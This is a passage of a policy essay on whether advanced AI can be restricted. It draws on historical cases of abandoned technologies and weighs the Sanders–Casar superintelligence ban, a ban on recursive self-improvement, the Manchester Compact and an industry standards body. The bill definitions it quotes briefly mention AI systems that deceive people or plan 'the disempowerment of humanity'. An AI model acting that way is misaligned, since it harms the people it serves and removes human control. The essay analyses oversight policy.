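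| Technology | Why governments dropped it | What they gave up |
|---|---|---|
| Most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programs that states began or considered | Allied protection, foreign pressure, cost, changes of government | A great deal in some cases |
| Nuclear-powered aircraft | Danger and cost, while missiles and refueling in flight did the same job | Little |
| Radiological "death dust" | Nuclear bombs were more useful | Little |
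| A bomb of 10 gigatons, about 670,000 times as powerful as Hiroshima's | No target required it | Almost nothing |
| Weather control in war | Doubtful results and public criticism | Probably little |
| OGAS, a Soviet computer network | Rivalry between ministries | Perhaps a great deal, though fear of the technology was not the reason |

Most of these technologies were promising, but few had shown that they worked better than what governments already had. Maas credits treaties with ending the weather control programs of the Vietnam era, but the United States stopped seeding clouds there in 1972, five years before states signed the treaty against hostile weather control. The survey also includes an American program to build "machines that think", which the Pentagon's research agency cut in the early 1990s. This case shows that an abandoned project may not mean lasting restraint, since other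 developers took up the same goal as soon as the technology improved.

A better counterexample is his report that people in England left mechanized sawmills unbuilt for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. Dutch mills had shown that the machines worked. If the account is right, investors' uncertainty about the penalty was enough to hold back a valuable technology, even though no ban existed.

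Maas argues that people tend to assume in hindsight that an abandoned technology was never much good, even where a government stopped because of risk or moral concern. His warning is fair and resembles Price and Tannenwald's argument about gas. But it is a reason to look for estimates of each technology's value from before the decision, which a short survey does not supply. He also finds that genuine concern about risks, treaties or public opinion explains only "a few cases".

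The nuclear programs are his best evidence. Several governments that could have built a bomb seriously considered it and had real enemies. No single term in the inequality explains why they stopped. American protection gave some of them an alternative, inspections made secret work riskier, and those that continued faced the threat of sanctions.

Maas does not expect AI to be easy to restrict. Technologies that governments abandoned often took a long time to build, earned nothing during development, belonged to a single institution, or frightened the public. He wrote in 2022 that AI mostly lacked these features. There are now more AI companies, and they earn far more from intermediate models than they did then. But public aversion to AI has also grown, which makes restriction easier. By November 2026, Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) described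 a national backlash that was already shaping the next Congress's plans.

### A ban on superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the most ambitious restriction in September 2026. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as systems that match or exceed human cognitive abilities across a broad range of tasks, or can easily be modified to do so. It also includes systems that can plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity". The bill would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written rules. Companies would have to submit their plans to the department before developing a system and get its approval before releasing it.

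The second definition shows why it is hard to ban something by its outcome. A developer has to know before training begins whether the law allows the model, and an inspector needs something to measure. Nobody can test whether a model could overpower humanity by letting it try. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* argues that if the only proof is the catastrophe itself, the law takes effect too late. The essay recommends banning specific precursors, as nuclear treaties did, with clear thresholds and strict liability, so prosecutors would not have to prove what the developer intended or knew.

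The bill tries to name precursors by listing six traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. It forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of them. The traits include helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving people, and being able to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Reason magazine points out that the bill's sponsors said in September that current models "can automate research to build smarter AI". If so, the bill would outlaw products that companies already sell.

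Sanders and Casar may intend that, but it means that *V* would be as high as for any restriction in history. A broad description of the traits covers the right models, but people would argue about which models those are. A lawmaker could define the traits more narrowly, for instance by the amount of computing used in training or by a score on a fixed test. Developers would then know which models the law covered, but they could build one just below the threshold, as Nvidia did with its chips. Giving a regulator power to update the thresholds would help with both problems, provided that it could keep pace with the industry.

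Casar has since suggested starting with a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI. He thinks it might win Republican votes. The bill would leave existing products on sale, so most doctors and programmers would lose nothing at first. Koonin's objection that no government could sustain a general limit on progress therefore applies less directly. But the bill would forbid the use of AI that the leading companies may value most, which happens inside their own offices, where *p* is lowest.

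The larger bill, which Casar pointed to when asked how the ban would work, mentions recursive self-improvement once and does not define it. Engineers at AI companies already use AI to write code, run experiments and suggest ideas, so a law would have to specify how much human involvement is enough. A company could satisfy a weak rule by having an employee approve each step without understanding it.

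### The Manchester Compact and the standards body

Two other proposals would begin with testing and disclosure. In one, Burnham wants the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, to sign a "Manchester Compact" at a summit in November 2027. According to the Prime Minister's Office, governments would agree that AI should do what people want and that people should be able to step in when it does not. Developers would report risks and incidents, independent experts would check their work, and governments would keep bad actors from getting the technology.

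In July 2026, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis proposed an American-led standards body that would vet the most capable models before release and slow the industry down if necessary (Constantin, 2026, *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*). He modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American stockbrokers police one another. By September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI. They had first wanted federal oversight (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that they then went ahead without the government and hoped to launch by early 2027.

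| Proposal | What it would limit | How it would detect a breach | What a violator would face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligence, and any system with a listed trait | A federal department reviews plans and models | Criminal penalties, including for recklessness |
| Ban on recursive self-improvement | AI that builds better AI | Not yet specified | Not yet specified |
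| Manchester Compact | No particular capability so far | Incident reports and independent checks | Nothing announced |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Possibly the release of models that fail its tests | Tests before release | No legal penalty unless a government adds one |

Hardly anyone would object to the compact's main principle, because a company cannot sell an AI system that nobody controls. Burnham has not yet said what a developer must do when it cannot show that it will stay in control of its next model, which is the part that would cost developers money. The UK AI Security Institute is due to publish draft standards before the G20's next meeting in Miami. Trump may not sign even a mild text. In September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president, according to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

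The standards body would lack the legal authority that makes FINRA effective. American law requires most stockbrokers to join FINRA, which can fine or expel them, and a federal agency supervises it. A voluntary body could embarrass a company that failed a test but could not stop it from leaving and releasing the model. In Rubio-Licht (2026), *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology warns that outside testers alone cannot change companies' behavior. An agreement among competitors to delay their products might also violate antitrust law unless the government approved it.

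Legislation could fill part of the gap. OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that would require leading developers to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Musk has suggested that American and Chinese companies test one another's models before release. Both plans would raise *p* and give governments practice at inspecting AI, though neither would ban any capability. A stricter agreement would need both the higher *p* and the practice.

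### Would restriction help the less careful?

McBride and Thierer argue in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties* (2025) that authoritarian governments would sign such treaties and cheat, while the United States would comply and lose its lead. They add that checking compliance would require deep access to models, data and code, which companies and governments are unlikely to grant. The secret Soviet biological weapons program is a good precedent for their fear of cheating.

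However, that program violated a treaty that had no inspections, and the Soviet Union did destroy its missiles under a treaty that had them. If an agreement ends when a rival cheats, an honest member's losses are also limited to those it suffers before it notices the cheating. The argument about access is weaker than it was in January 2025, since developers now give the British institute models with the safeguards switched off. But Britain is an ally of the United States, and an American company would be much less willing to open its systems to Chinese inspectors. Nobody has yet shown that inspectors could check a model without learning how to copy it.

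The objection is strongest against restrictions that bind only one country. Casar acknowledges that some people in the technology industry oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. His bill would direct the new department to seek an agreement, but the domestic pause would not depend on one. A version that took effect only when China accepted the same limits would address the objection, but it would also let China decide whether the law ever applied.

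### What delay would cost

Restriction could also mean giving up large benefits, and lifting it later would not help patients who had died waiting for a treatment. McBride and Thierer point to benefits in health care, science and defense, and Maas observes that even the people most worried about AI often expect safe systems to help prevent other catastrophes.

Suppose advanced AI would bring the same benefits every year for 50 years, unless it causes a catastrophe that ends them. Waiting one year gives up one fiftieth of the benefits, or 2 percent. Counting only those benefits, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by at least about two percentage points. A catastrophe would also destroy much that people already have, so a smaller reduction could be enough. The result depends on how much safer a year's delay would make the technology, and experts disagree widely about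 that. The delay might not reduce the risk at all if nobody worked on safety during it.

The argument that a wanted capability can be restricted is stronger for a delay with a clear end than for an open-ended ban. The biologists who paused some recombinant DNA experiments in 1974 had planned a meeting to decide how to resume. Under the Sanders and Casar bill, development would resume once the new department had its rules and review process in place, so a government that never finished them could make the pause permanent.
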